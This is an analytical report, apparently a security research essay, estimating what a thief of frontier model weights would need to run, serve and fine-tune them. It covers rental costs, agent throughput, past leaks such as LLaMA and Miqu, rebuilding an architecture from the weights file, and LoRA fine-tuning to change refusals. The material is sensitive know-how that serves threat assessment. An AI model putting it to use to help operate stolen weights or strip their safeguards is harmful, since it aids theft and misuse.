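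These thieves got access to models that the cloud company was already running, but someone with their own weights file needs a machine to load it on. A stolen account that can also rent GPU nodes would provide one. At DigitalOcean's price, $46,000 would pay for about 42 B300 nodes for a day. Few accounts can rent that many, because cloud companies limit how many GPUs each customer can start, and the owner will eventually notice the bill. Such access might last for hours or days, so a thief could use the model but not rely on keeping the access.

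Servers that owners have left open to the internet are far more numerous, but most are far too small to run a frontier model. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 machines in 130 countries that ran Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, and accepted requests from anyone. Many were on home or office connections. A typical machine of this sort has a single graphics card and runs a model with a few billion parameters.

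Combining them would not produce a usable datacenter. Holding Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take about 195 machines with 8-gigabyte graphics cards. If each machine held its own share of the layers, every token would have to pass through all 195 in turn. At 50 milliseconds per hop, an ordinary delay between distant internet connections, one token would take almost ten seconds, not counting computation. Cards with 24 gigabytes would cut this to about three seconds, which is no better than Bambini's laptop. The model would also stop running whenever an owner turned a machine off.

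Hijacked business servers are a more serious possibility. Also in 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters running Ray, software that AI companies use to spread work over many GPUs. Some of those clusters had datacenter chips, and a large enough one could hold a trillion-parameter model. The attackers mostly used them to mine cryptocurrency, which works on any number of chips and loses little when the owner cuts off access. Losing access would disrupt a model that size more, because it needs all of its chips at once and has to load more than a terabyte before it can produce any output.

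### An individual, a criminal group and a state

For an individual, renting is by far the most realistic route. Eight hours on Hyperstack's four H100 nodes would cost $512, and a weekend about $3,100. A month on the cheapest suitable hardware costs $32,500, more than most people can afford but less than the $64,000 price of Ziskind's four Macs. Renting also leaves an account and payment record with the provider. The lack of public software for a closed model may well be a harder obstacle than the money.

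A criminal group that earns millions could afford to rent three B300 nodes for a year, at about $1.2 million, or to buy two H200 servers for $640,000 to $840,000. If it buys the servers, no provider can shut the model down, but the group needs a place with enough power and cooling. A year of steady use makes sense only if the model brings in more than it costs, and a group that needs it only occasionally would do better renting by the day.

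A state could easily afford the hardware. IntuitionLabs puts the price of a rack of 72 GB300 chips at $3 million to $6.5 million. The rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, more than twice what GPT-5.5 would need under Li's highest estimate. China has far more hardware than that within its borders, whichever estimate of the restricted chips is right. Countries with little AI hardware of their own, such as North Korea, would have to obtain a rack or two, far less than the Texas smugglers admitted to handling. Export controls might still limit how many people a state could serve with a stolen model, or whether it could train a successor, because both take thousands of chips.

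## How much work could a thief get out of a stolen model?

A node with eight B300 chips rents for about $45 an hour whether one person uses it or sixty. Running Kimi K3 for one person, it generates roughly 100 tokens per second. When it handles many requests at once, its total output is far higher than the speed any one user sees.

### Many requests in one pass

Serving software does this by batching, which means running one token from each request in progress through the model together. The chips go through the 93 layers once and stop to combine partial results as often as they would for a single request, but they produce a new token for every request. The extra arithmetic makes the pass take longer, but the time grows far more slowly than the number of requests.

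Openzeka (2026), a Turkish distributor of Nvidia hardware, measured response speed on eight B300s with prompts and answers of 128 tokens each. With one request, each new token took 9.5 milliseconds. With 64 requests at once, it took 30.8 milliseconds, but the chips produced 64 tokens in that time, one for each request.

| Requests at once | Tokens/s for each | Tokens/s in total | Total with a draft model |
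|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 101 | 188 |
| 4 | 73 | 293 | 398 |
| 16 | 44 | 703 | 698 |
| 32 | 35 | 1,126 | 740 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,759 | 717 |

The last column adds speculative decoding, which nearly doubles the speed for one user. With more than 16 requests at once, it lowers the total speed, because the chips check wrong guesses when they could be working on other requests.

Longer prompts reduce total output. Lambda gave 16 B200 chips 32 requests at once, each with 8,192 tokens to read and 2,048 to write. The chips wrote 298 tokens per second in total, about nine for each request, and the first token took more than nine seconds on average to arrive. Openzeka got almost four times that output from half as many chips, but Lambda's prompts were 64 times as long. Lambda also split the model's layers evenly between two servers, so every token had to cross the network between them.

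Lambda's total rises from 298 to 1,492 tokens per second when prompt tokens are counted, so published speeds depend heavily on whether they include prompts. Openzeka's 1,759 tokens per second with 64 requests comes to about 220 written tokens per second per chip. vLLM's developers reported more than 2,000 per chip, and their published test has about eight prompt tokens for every written one. If their figure counts both, about a ninth of it, or 220 tokens per second, is written tokens. That matches Openzeka's result, so the vLLM figure very likely includes prompts.

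### What a working agent uses

An agent reads vastly more than it writes. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents spent 2,783 hours responding to requests. On average, one hour of that looked like this:

- The model received 19.7 million tokens of input.
- About 18.9 million of those were text it had already processed, which the server reused from a saved KV cache.
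- The other 0.84 million needed processing.
- The model wrote 67,000 tokens, including its reasoning.
- Tools, such as programs the agent had started, ran for about 36 minutes of the hour.

The input is so large because an agent works in short steps. The model writes a command, a tool runs it, and the model gets the whole conversation back with the result added. In the median step, the model received about 119,000 old tokens and 875 new ones, and wrote 214.

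SemiAnalysis built a speed test, AgentX, around this pattern. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*, it replays 393 recorded coding sessions, and each simulated agent waits for its answer, and for any tools, before sending the next request. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) gives 6,083 tokens per second per chip when each agent receives text at 50 tokens per second. That count includes the reused input. For one node at DigitalOcean's price:

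6,083 × 8 chips × 3,600 seconds ≈ 175 million tokens per hour

175 million ÷ 19.8 million per agent ≈ 9 agents

$45.20 ÷ 175 ≈ $0.26 per million tokens

SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — B200 vs B300* reports a similar count of about ten agents on a B300 system at nearly the same speed. The next table combines its agent counts with the cheapest rents for each chip, and assumes that the thief keeps the hardware busy all the time.

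| Hardware | Tokens/s for each agent | Agents at once | Cost per million tokens | Cost per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One B300 node, $45.20 an hour | 53 | about 10 | $0.27 | $4.50 |
| | 98 | about 6 | $0.38 | $7.50 |
| | 142 | about 2 | $0.75 | $22.60 |
| Two B200 nodes, $56 an hour | 53 | about 19 | $0.17 | $2.90 |
| | 98 | about 8 | $0.35 | $7.00 |
| | 142 | about 5 | $0.55 | $11.20 |

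The estimate of 19 agents on B200s may be too high. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* (2026) gives a throughput about a third lower at 50 tokens per second, which would mean 12 or 13 agents.

For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million reused input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An hour of the agent in *TraceLab* would cost about $9.20 at those prices. Someone renting a B300 node to run the model would need to keep about five agents working constantly for renting to be cheaper than paying Moonshot AI.

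Tokens are only a rough measure of work, since AgentX does not check whether an agent's work is good. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 office tasks, such as making spreadsheets and presentations. Kimi K3 took an average of 56 minutes and $10.57 per task and met 51% of the grading criteria, the second-best result at the time. Judging by that cost, a busy B300 node could attempt about 200 such tasks a day at a little over $5 each, and much of the work would need correcting.

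These are also best cases for a thief, because engineers at several companies spent weeks tuning the software for Kimi K3. Results are much worse without that work. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists the H200 at 70 tokens per second per chip, and at that rate a single agent would occupy almost 80 chips. The figure is the same at every speed listed, so it probably comes from a single run. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) say in *AgentX* that the result was poor partly because Nvidia and vLLM's developers had not tuned Kimi K3 for that generation of chips. The B200 also did badly at first, because vLLM could not combine speculative decoding with a model whose layers were split between servers. A thief with a closed model might have to do all this tuning alone.

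### One slow agent at home

The same hour of agent work takes much longer on a home cluster. With 120,000 tokens of context, ciprianveg's sixteen DGX Sparks read 650 tokens per second and wrote 11.3. At those speeds, they would take about 22 minutes to read the 0.84 million new tokens and 99 minutes to write the 67,000. With 36 minutes for the tools, the total comes to more than two and a half hours. Ziskind's four Macs would take nearly three hours at their reported speeds. Either cluster would complete about nine agent-hours of work a day, compared with 240 for one B300 node.

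A private cluster can avoid reprocessing some input. Cloud services discard a user's KV cache after a while, often while the user is thinking, and Zhu and colleagues found that such losses accounted for most of the newly processed input. A thief running one agent could keep its cache for as long as the cluster stayed on. Running several agents together would use the machines better but make each agent even slower.

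Ziskind's app build is the closest we have to a direct comparison between a home cluster and the cloud. According to MindStudio's *Kimi K3 on 4 Mac Studios vs Abacus AI Supercomputer*, the task was to build a website for trading computing power, with made-up data, a dark mode and basic tests. The Macs took about four hours and the cloud service about 15 minutes, and both produced a working app.

The hardware explains only part of the 16-fold gap. The cloud service offered Kimi K3 but used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 for this job, with a different agent program, while the Macs ran a heavily compressed Kimi K3. Some models also take more steps to finish a task. In Artificial Analysis' office tests, Kimi K3 averaged 83 turns per task, against 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5. If the choice of model also made a 2.5-fold difference here, the hardware and its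 software would still account for a factor of about six. This is a rough guess, because each system built the app only once.

Four hours is a manageable wait for someone who wants one app and can leave the machines running overnight. But the Macs could do little else in that time, while the cloud company could keep serving its other customers.

### What a stolen model is worth

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which is "negligible" compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. Nevo's main example of misuse was biological weapons.

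Nevo's figure of half a cent per thousand tokens is about right for a busy server. With 64 requests at once, Openzeka's node generates 6.3 million tokens an hour, which works out to 0.7 cents per thousand at DigitalOcean's price. A thief using the same node alone would pay 12 cents per thousand, or 7 with a draft model. That is 14 to 25 times Nevo's figure, but still trivial for a small job. The table shows how long it would take to generate one 5,000-token answer, including the reasoning, and how long it would take to generate 200.

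| Hardware | One answer | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One B300 node, one user | 50 seconds | under 3 hours, about $125 |
| Four Mac Studios | 6 minutes | 19 hours |
| MacBook Pro at 0.5 tokens/s | nearly 3 hours | 23 days |

Nevo's argument holds up well for harms that depend on one very good answer, or on a few hundred, because lack of computing power will do little to prevent them. The user still has to recognise a correct answer and be able to act on it, and the laptop runs a 3-bit copy that may be worse than the original. Nevo also said it was unclear whether language models could yet make a decisive difference to biological weapons, but was talking about the much weaker models of 2024.

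In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty essay, Banerjee argues that a thief could not profit from selling public access to the model, because even a state such as Russia lacks the GPUs and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. The weights also reveal the model's architecture but little about how the developer trained it. Banerjee doubts that another state would pay $100 million or more for them, partly because open-weight models may be only a few months behind. Banerjee sees two main remaining attractions: misuse after removing the safeguards, and early access to an unreleased model, if it is good enough at AI research to help a lagging country catch up.

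Banerjee and Nevo therefore agree on misuse. Banerjee's case against selling access is right about scale but weaker on price. Running one agent for an hour costs about $4.50 on a full B300 node, while Zhu and colleagues' agents would have cost about $14.50 an hour at Anthropic's and OpenAI's list prices. A thief could undercut those prices if enough customers kept the node full, but one node serves only about ten agents, too few to threaten a large AI company. The company could also cut its prices, since SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) puts the cost on the best hardware, racks of GB300 chips, at $0.08 per million tokens, less than a third of the thief's cost. Banerjee adds that a developer could recognise its own model by training it to react to a secret phrase.

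Price matters much less if the thief sells something the developer refuses to sell, such as a model that helps with crimes. Customers who only chat also need far less computing power than agents. Openzeka estimated that one B300 node could serve 427 people who each pause for 45 seconds between questions. That estimate was based on 128-token answers. With 5,000-token answers, the same method gives about 40 people at a cost of roughly $1 an hour each, which is low enough that a criminal group could make money.

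Some harms require a large amount of work from the model. One B300 node running ten agents around the clock provides 240 agent-hours a day for $1,085. That might be enough for a gang that wants to search many companies' software for weaknesses. Sending scam messages in bulk would take even less, but a thief could probably do that with a small open model and has little reason to steal a frontier one.

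Running a thousand agents takes about 100 B300 nodes, or 800 chips, and costs about $40 million a year at DigitalOcean's rental rate. That is four times the threshold in the new US rule on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. A state or a rival developer could pay for it, but few criminal groups could, and an individual could not. On SemiAnalysis' figures, one rack of 72 GB300 chips would support about 105 agents, so ten racks would be enough for a thousand, and would cost $30 million to $65 million to buy.

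Faster AI research, the second attraction Banerjee names, becomes relevant at this scale. Renting hardware for a thousand agents would cost much less than the hundreds of millions that Nevo estimated for training a frontier model. But the agents would have to run experiments, as human AI researchers do, and a country short of chips would have to divide them between the stolen model and those experiments.

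## Is the weights file enough, and what have past leaks shown?

A rented node is useless without software that can run the model. With Kimi K3 this was hardly a problem, because Moonshot AI helped outside programmers prepare the software before publishing the weights. Someone holding a closed model's files might have to write that software alone.

### What a model needs besides its weights

To use the tables of numbers in a weights file, a program needs the model's architecture. The architecture sets out which tables to multiply together, in what order, and what to do to the results in between. Developers usually keep its main settings in a short configuration file and its calculations in code.

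The model also needs its tokenizer, the list that matches each piece of text to a number. If "cat" is number 40,000 in the developer's list, software with a different list will send the model a different number, which stands for some other word.

A chat model has a prompt format too. Its training conversations used special tokens to mark where each speaker's text began, and it works badly without them. Kimi K3's format is so intricate that Moonshot AI builds prompts with a Python program instead of the usual text template. vLLM's developers had to reproduce that program and write another to separate the model's reasoning, answers and tool requests. Kimi K3 still sometimes wrote a tool request in a form that the second program wasn't written to handle, so the request came back empty.

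Speed depends on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, and often on a draft model for speculative decoding. Umans, a company that sells access to open models, reports in *Kimi K3 from day zero* that Kimi K3's download does not include a draft model. Others had to train one. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a draft model for SGLang, the main open-source alternative to vLLM, that raised the speed for one user from about 113 to about 423 tokens per second. A thief could run a stolen model without this speedup, but not without its architecture and tokenizer.

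### What a thief could work out from the file

A weights file normally lists each table with its name and dimensions. From Kimi K3's files, anyone can count the layers and the experts and see that each expert consists of three tables, a pattern common enough for an engineer to recognise. The table that turns tokens into numbers has one row per token, so its dimensions give the size of the vocabulary.

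The number of experts the router picks for each token is a setting that does not appear in any table, so a thief without the configuration file would have to find it by experiment. In the *WARP* tests, Kimi K3 broke down with 4 experts per token instead of 16 but lost only some accuracy with 8. A thief who tried only 8 might therefore never notice the mistake, but trying several values and measuring how well the model predicted ordinary text would probably show that 16 worked best.

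The weights file also leaves out some formulas. Each expert applies an activation function, a simple nonlinear function, between two multiplications. Most recent models use one called SwiGLU, but Kimi K3 uses SiTU, and the tables look the same either way. The tables usually also lack the settings that encode each token's position in the text. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a short forum discussion, reasonably suggests that a thief could try each standard activation function and see which scores best.

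Trial and error works less well when the model contains something new. Kimi K3 uses a design called Attention Residuals, in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of the outputs of earlier blocks of layers instead of only the output of the layer before it. The learned part is a short list of numbers for each step. A thief would see the lists but would have to guess what they were for. Until the guess was roughly right, the model would produce noise, with little sign of which guesses were close.

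One participant in the forum discussion guessed that rebuilding a model from named tables alone would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. The upper end assumes that the thief has to reinvent the developer's methods. The same person noted that programmers needed a decent amount of effort to get Google's Gemma working properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty program to start from. Several participants thought it unrealistic that a thief would have only the weights, because someone who can take them can probably take some of the code too.

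Stolen code would solve most of these problems, though it might not run on the thief's machines. Google, for example, serves its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, so a thief would need to rewrite the fastest parts of that code for rented Nvidia hardware.

### Leaks of models with familiar designs

Four leaks between 2022 and 2024 gave outsiders model weights that the developer had not released to them, or had not released yet. In each case the model's design was already public or nearly public.

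| Model | Date of leak | Parameters | Size of files | Basis of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | October 2022 | about 1 billion | about 50 GB, main model 4 GB | Stable Diffusion |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | 7 to 65 billion | 219 GB | Meta's own paper and code |
| Mistral's Miqu | January 2024 | 70 billion | 25 to 49 GB per version | Llama 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | about 820 GB | Llama 3 |

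The American company NovelAI had sold its anime-style image generator for only a few days when hackers leaked the model and much of the company's source code. The model was a retrained version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download, so existing programs could run it almost at once on an ordinary gaming card. Its pictures did not quite match those from the official service at first, so users compared a standard test image of an anime character from each and adjusted the settings until the two matched. One missing setting was which layer's output to use from the text encoder, the part of the model that interprets the prompt. Hobbyists then blended the leaked model into many of the anime image models that circulated over the next year.

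Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. The download included the tokenizer and small files with the main settings, and Meta had already published a paper and code for running the models. That code expected eight datacenter chips for the largest version, which had 65 billion parameters. On 10 March, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which compressed the weights to 4 bits each and ran the smallest version on a MacBook. Within days others ran the largest version on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes of memory, and the smallest on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, at about ten seconds per token.

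That same month, researchers at Stanford, who had legitimate access to LLaMA, spent less than $600 training its smallest version to follow instructions, and hobbyists soon repeated the training on single gaming cards. Meta sent takedown requests, then released the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use in July 2023. The most lasting project to come out of LLaMA is probably llama.cpp. Many people now use it to run open models at home, and some of the Kimi K3 runs described earlier used it.

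Miqu is the closest thing to a leaked commercial language model. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A few days later Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an early customer's employee had leaked it, and said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. The files were in llama.cpp's format, which stores the weights, tokenizer and settings together, so people could run the model the same day on two gaming graphics cards or a Mac with enough memory. The uploader also explained the prompt format and warned users not to change the position settings.

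A thief who gets only a compressed copy of a model can still modify it. The best leaked version of Miqu stored about 5 bits per weight. Someone expanded the weights back to 16 bits so that ordinary training tools could use them, though this could not restore the lost precision. Even so, hobbyists fine-tuned Miqu, merged it with other models and repeated some of its layers to make a 120-billion-parameter version. Midnight Miqu, a merged model for writing fiction, was popular for months.

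The fourth leak, of Llama 3.1 405B, mattered less because Meta published the model with full documentation a day later, so outsiders never had to manage without Meta's help. Two days after the leak, EXO Labs showed a 4-bit version running on two MacBooks. However, Llama 3.1 used a new formula for positions in long texts. Although this was a small change to a familiar design and Meta had documented it, llama.cpp did not support it until several days after the release. Until then, the smaller models in the family, which used the same formula, handled short texts well and long ones badly in llama.cpp.

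The Llama models and Miqu are dense models that use ordinary attention, and NovelAI's model was small and had a public design. Once the files were public, thousands of people could also work on them together and compare results. A thief who keeps a closed model secret does not have that help, and would give up sole possession by publishing it.

### What it took to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 gives a better idea of the work a new design requires, since the software that runs it had to change in several places at once. Moonshot AI announced the model in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. In a preview five days before the release, vLLM (2026) said that Moonshot AI had shared details of the architecture early and contributed code. Engineers from Inferact, Nvidia and AMD also worked on the software. vLLM's release notes list nine separate sets of changes for Kimi K3 in the version that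 added support for it.

The hardest part was prefix caching, which saves the KV cache for a text so that the program doesn't have to process the same text again. With ordinary attention this is easy because the cache entries never change, so two requests that start with the same 50,000 tokens can share the first 50,000 entries. Most of Kimi K3's layers instead keep one summary and overwrite it with every token, so a program can only resume from a point where it saved a copy of the summary.

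Saving a copy after every token would be far too expensive. LMSYS puts the summaries for one request at about 54 megabytes and the ordinary cache at about 27 kilobytes per token:

54 MB ÷ 27 KB ≈ 2,000

One saved copy therefore takes as much space as 2,000 tokens of ordinary cache. vLLM's developers redesigned its cache manager to save copies only at useful points, such as the end of each prompt, and to keep them synchronized with the ordinary entries.

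All this matters to someone running an agent, but not to someone who asks one question at a time. At each step, an agent's model receives the whole conversation again, typically about 120,000 tokens, with only a little new text. ciprianveg's home cluster read long prompts at 650 tokens per second. At that speed, rereading everything would take about three minutes per step, while reading only the new tokens would take little more than a second.

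The kernels mostly affected speed. None of LMSYS's existing kernels for experts fitted Kimi K3, so its engineers started with a working version and improved it in 15 steps. The first version generated 44 tokens per second for one user, and the last generated 112.5. About 40% of the gain came from faster communication between the chips, and Nvidia supplied some of the kernels. Even at the original speed, a 5,000-token answer took less than two minutes, which would be fast enough for a thief who wants a few answers. The improvements matter much more to someone running many agents.

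Hidden mistakes are a more serious problem for a thief. An early version of LMSYS's code recalculated part of the attention summary with a slightly wrong formula, so the stored summary drifted from its true value while every output looked correct. LMSYS's engineers found the error and rebuilt the code to match the results of a reference program exactly, which a thief without such a program could not do.

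There are partial substitutes. If the developer sells access to the stolen model, the thief can compare their copy's answers with those of the official service, much as NovelAI's users compared test images. The thief can also compare benchmark scores with those the developer published. When vLLM's developers checked their own work this way, Kimi K3 scored 93.9% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. An unreleased model has neither a public service nor published scores.

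Running the model is much easier once good software exists. Umans had no advance briefing from Moonshot AI, but it had Kimi K3 live on its service before the end of release day. Umans started from the public download and the new versions of vLLM and SGLang, which it credits for making this possible. Its first set-up, 16 B200 chips running vLLM, could safely handle only two agents at a time, and it spent the following week testing better set-ups.

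Kimi K3 was also unusually well documented. Moonshot AI published a 47-page technical report and its own code for the new kind of attention, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot AI had introduced that attention in Kimi Linear, a much smaller open model that vLLM already supported. Someone who stole a closed model with an equally unusual design would have none of this unless they stole it too. A fairly conventional closed model might need only a few weeks of work from a good engineer, but outsiders don't know which closed models are conventional.

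### How far coding agents reduce the work

No one seems to have published a test of AI agents rebuilding a large model's software from its weights alone, so any estimate of how much they would help has to be based on the kind of work involved.

Much of this work suits agents. LMSYS's engineers improved their kernels by changing one thing, measuring the speed, checking that the model still solved school mathematics problems, and repeating. An agent can run such a loop unattended. Trying different activation functions or numbers of experts is similar, because each attempt gets a score. Converting code from one kind of chip to another is also well defined if the old version still runs and the agent can compare the two versions.

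The thief would not need a closed company's agent for this work, because anyone can run Kimi K3 privately, and it scored about the same as the best closed models on the July 2026 command-line tests. But each test of a trillion-parameter model needs a machine that can hold it, so the search costs at least $45 an hour in rent, and reloading the weights after each crash takes several minutes.

Agents would help least with an unpublished mechanism, where the first task is to work out what the developer invented. They could also miss errors like the one in LMSYS's code, since an agent that judged its work by reading the output would have accepted that version. Agents probably turn weeks of work into days when the design is familiar or the thief has the code. It is unknown how much time they would save on a design as new as Kimi K3's with no documentation.

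### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Closed weights have run lawfully outside the developer's usual datacenters. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025) announced an agreement to install one of its reasoning models, with Microsoft's help, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three American nuclear weapons laboratories would share it.

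Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported on 28 August that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Together they could hold Kimi K3's weights more than 150 times over, so there was no shortage of hardware.

*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a magazine report based on a visit to the laboratory, describes how o3's weights were delivered. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights. Van der Weij quotes the scene in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

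About four months passed between the agreement and the delivery, though contracts and security may account for most of that. Los Alamos also had help from the model's developer, which a thief would not have. The case is good evidence that a closed model can run on a customer's machine, cut off from the internet and OpenAI's servers, but we can learn little from it about how hard the move would be for someone with only the weights.

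### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of anyone stealing a closed frontier model's weights. The leaked NovelAI and Miqu models were proprietary, but neither was a frontier language model.

A theft could still have happened without the public learning of it, because developers may not notice a theft or may not announce it. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology, but did not get into the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported it.

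The best-known recent case involves an OpenAI engineer. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). On 9 October the FBI arrested the engineer, a Saudi national, who was charged with using a device to intercept conversations. The complaint alleges that meetings in the room often covered confidential research and product plans.

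On 13 October, OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, Associated Press). Six weeks later, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported prosecutors' further allegations that the engineer had uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. We can't tell from OpenAI's October statement what was in those files.

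A recorder or camera could capture know-how that the weights lack, though it is a poor tool for stealing the weights themselves, which take up more than a terabyte. RAND warns that a developer's methods can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. If a thief already had the weights, a few sentences about how the model mixes the outputs of its layers could save a lot of guessing.

American officials' broadest public accusations concern distillation rather than stolen weights. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese AI firms had run large distillation campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation uses only the rival model's answers, so the company doesn't have to work out an unfamiliar architecture and can run the result on software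 it already has.

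## Can a stolen model be fine-tuned without a datacenter?

A stolen model has the same refusals and skill gaps as the developer's copy, and changing either requires fine-tuning. For a model the size of Kimi K3, fine-tuning can take barely more memory than running the model or almost thirty times as much, depending on how many weights the thief trains.

### What training keeps in memory

Training repeats one step many times. The machine runs a batch of example texts through the model, then works backward from the last layer to the first to calculate a gradient for every weight. The gradient is how much the model's prediction error would change if that weight were increased slightly. A part of the program called the optimizer then changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

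A single gradient is noisy, so the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight. The average of recent gradients steadies the direction of each change to the weight, and the average of their squares sets its size. Adam also needs a precise copy of the weight, because one change is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. Yang, Lin and colleagues (*OOM*, 2026) count 12 bytes per weight for these three numbers. The machine must also store a working copy of the weight and its gradient.

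| Stored for each trained weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Average of recent gradients | 4 |
| Average of their squares | 4 |
| 16-bit working copy | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| Total | 16 |

Any weights that the thief leaves alone take up only their normal space, so:

training memory ≈ 16 bytes × trained weights + size of the frozen weights + activations

Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, is a small datacenter job for Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and training takes 16 bytes of memory for each, or 44.8 terabytes in total. The published files take up only 1.56 terabytes. The job would need twenty B300 servers with a fast network between them. Renting all twenty at DigitalOcean's rate would cost about $900 an hour, or $43,000 for a weekend.

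Activations, the last term, are the numbers that each layer computes in the forward pass and that the backward pass uses again. Yang and colleagues give the space for the layers' inputs alone as 2 bytes × layers × tokens in the batch × size of the hidden state. Kimi K3 has 93 layers and a hidden state of 7,168 numbers, so each token takes 1.3 megabytes. A batch of eight texts with 4,096 tokens each takes about 44 gigabytes.

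Saving all the intermediate results inside the layers would take far more memory. The 16 experts for one token produce at least 197 kilobytes of them per layer, compared with 14 kilobytes for the layer's input. Training programs therefore usually save only the inputs and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches each layer, which slows training. They can also move saved numbers to the server's ordinary memory. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that doing this selectively freed 10% to 18% of GPU memory and slowed training by 2% or less.

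### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's own weights and trains a small correction to each table:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, is small. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026), a typical small project, uses 8. W holds m × n numbers, while A and B together hold only r × (m + n). The product BA is as large as W, but it can express only r independent patterns of change. The software never has to build BA, because for an input x it can compute Wx and B(Ax) separately and add them.

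Take one of the three tables in a Kimi K3 expert, at rank 8:

W: 3,584 × 3,072 = 11,010,048 weights, frozen

A and B: 8 × (3,584 + 3,072) = 53,248 weights, trained

The trained part is half a percent of the table. Across all three tables in all 82,432 experts, there are 13.2 billion trained weights. At 16 bytes each, they need 211 gigabytes, on top of the 1.56 terabytes of frozen weights.

| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 | Trained weights | Memory before activations | B300 servers |
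|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.8 trillion | 44.8 TB | 20 |
| LoRA on every expert | 13.2 billion | 1.77 TB | 1 |
| LoRA on the shared parts only | roughly 0.2 billion | 1.56 TB | 1 |

A thief who can rent the server to run Kimi K3 can therefore, in principle, fine-tune it on the same server, with about 500 gigabytes left for activations.

LoRA limits how much a model can learn. In September 2025 John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab compared it with full fine-tuning. The two did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as the LoRA tables covered the parts of the model that hold most of its weights and not just attention. LoRA fell behind once the dataset held more information than the small tables could store. That would matter little for changing a model's manner but could matter a lot for teaching it a new field.

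### Why very large models are awkward to train

Kimi K3's experts come in a 4-bit format. If neighbouring values in that format are 0.1 apart, a training step that moves a weight by 0.0001 changes nothing, because the result rounds back to the original value. LoRA avoids this by leaving the frozen weights at 4 bits and training A and B at higher precision. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues used this approach, in a method called QLoRA, to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte card. Adding BA into W afterwards and rounding to 4 bits again could erase much of the correction, so it is safer to keep A and B separate and do slightly more arithmetic when running the model.

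Before full fine-tuning, the thief has to expand compressed weights to higher precision, as hobbyists did with Miqu, but this does not restore the lost detail. A thief who took a developer's 16-bit copy would therefore be better placed to retrain the model than one who took the 4-bit copy from the servers that handle customer requests.

Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to fine-tune because most experts process very little of the training data. Kimi K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts in each layer for each token, so the average expert learns from fewer than 2% of the tokens, and qtum's count suggests that some process a thousand times fewer than others. An expert that processes no tokens in a batch gets no gradient from it, so a small, narrow dataset may retrain a few frequently used experts and leave the rest unchanged. A method called DenseMixer addresses this by running every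 expert on every token during training. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) points out that this gives up the efficiency that made the design attractive, because all the experts then have to be in GPU memory.

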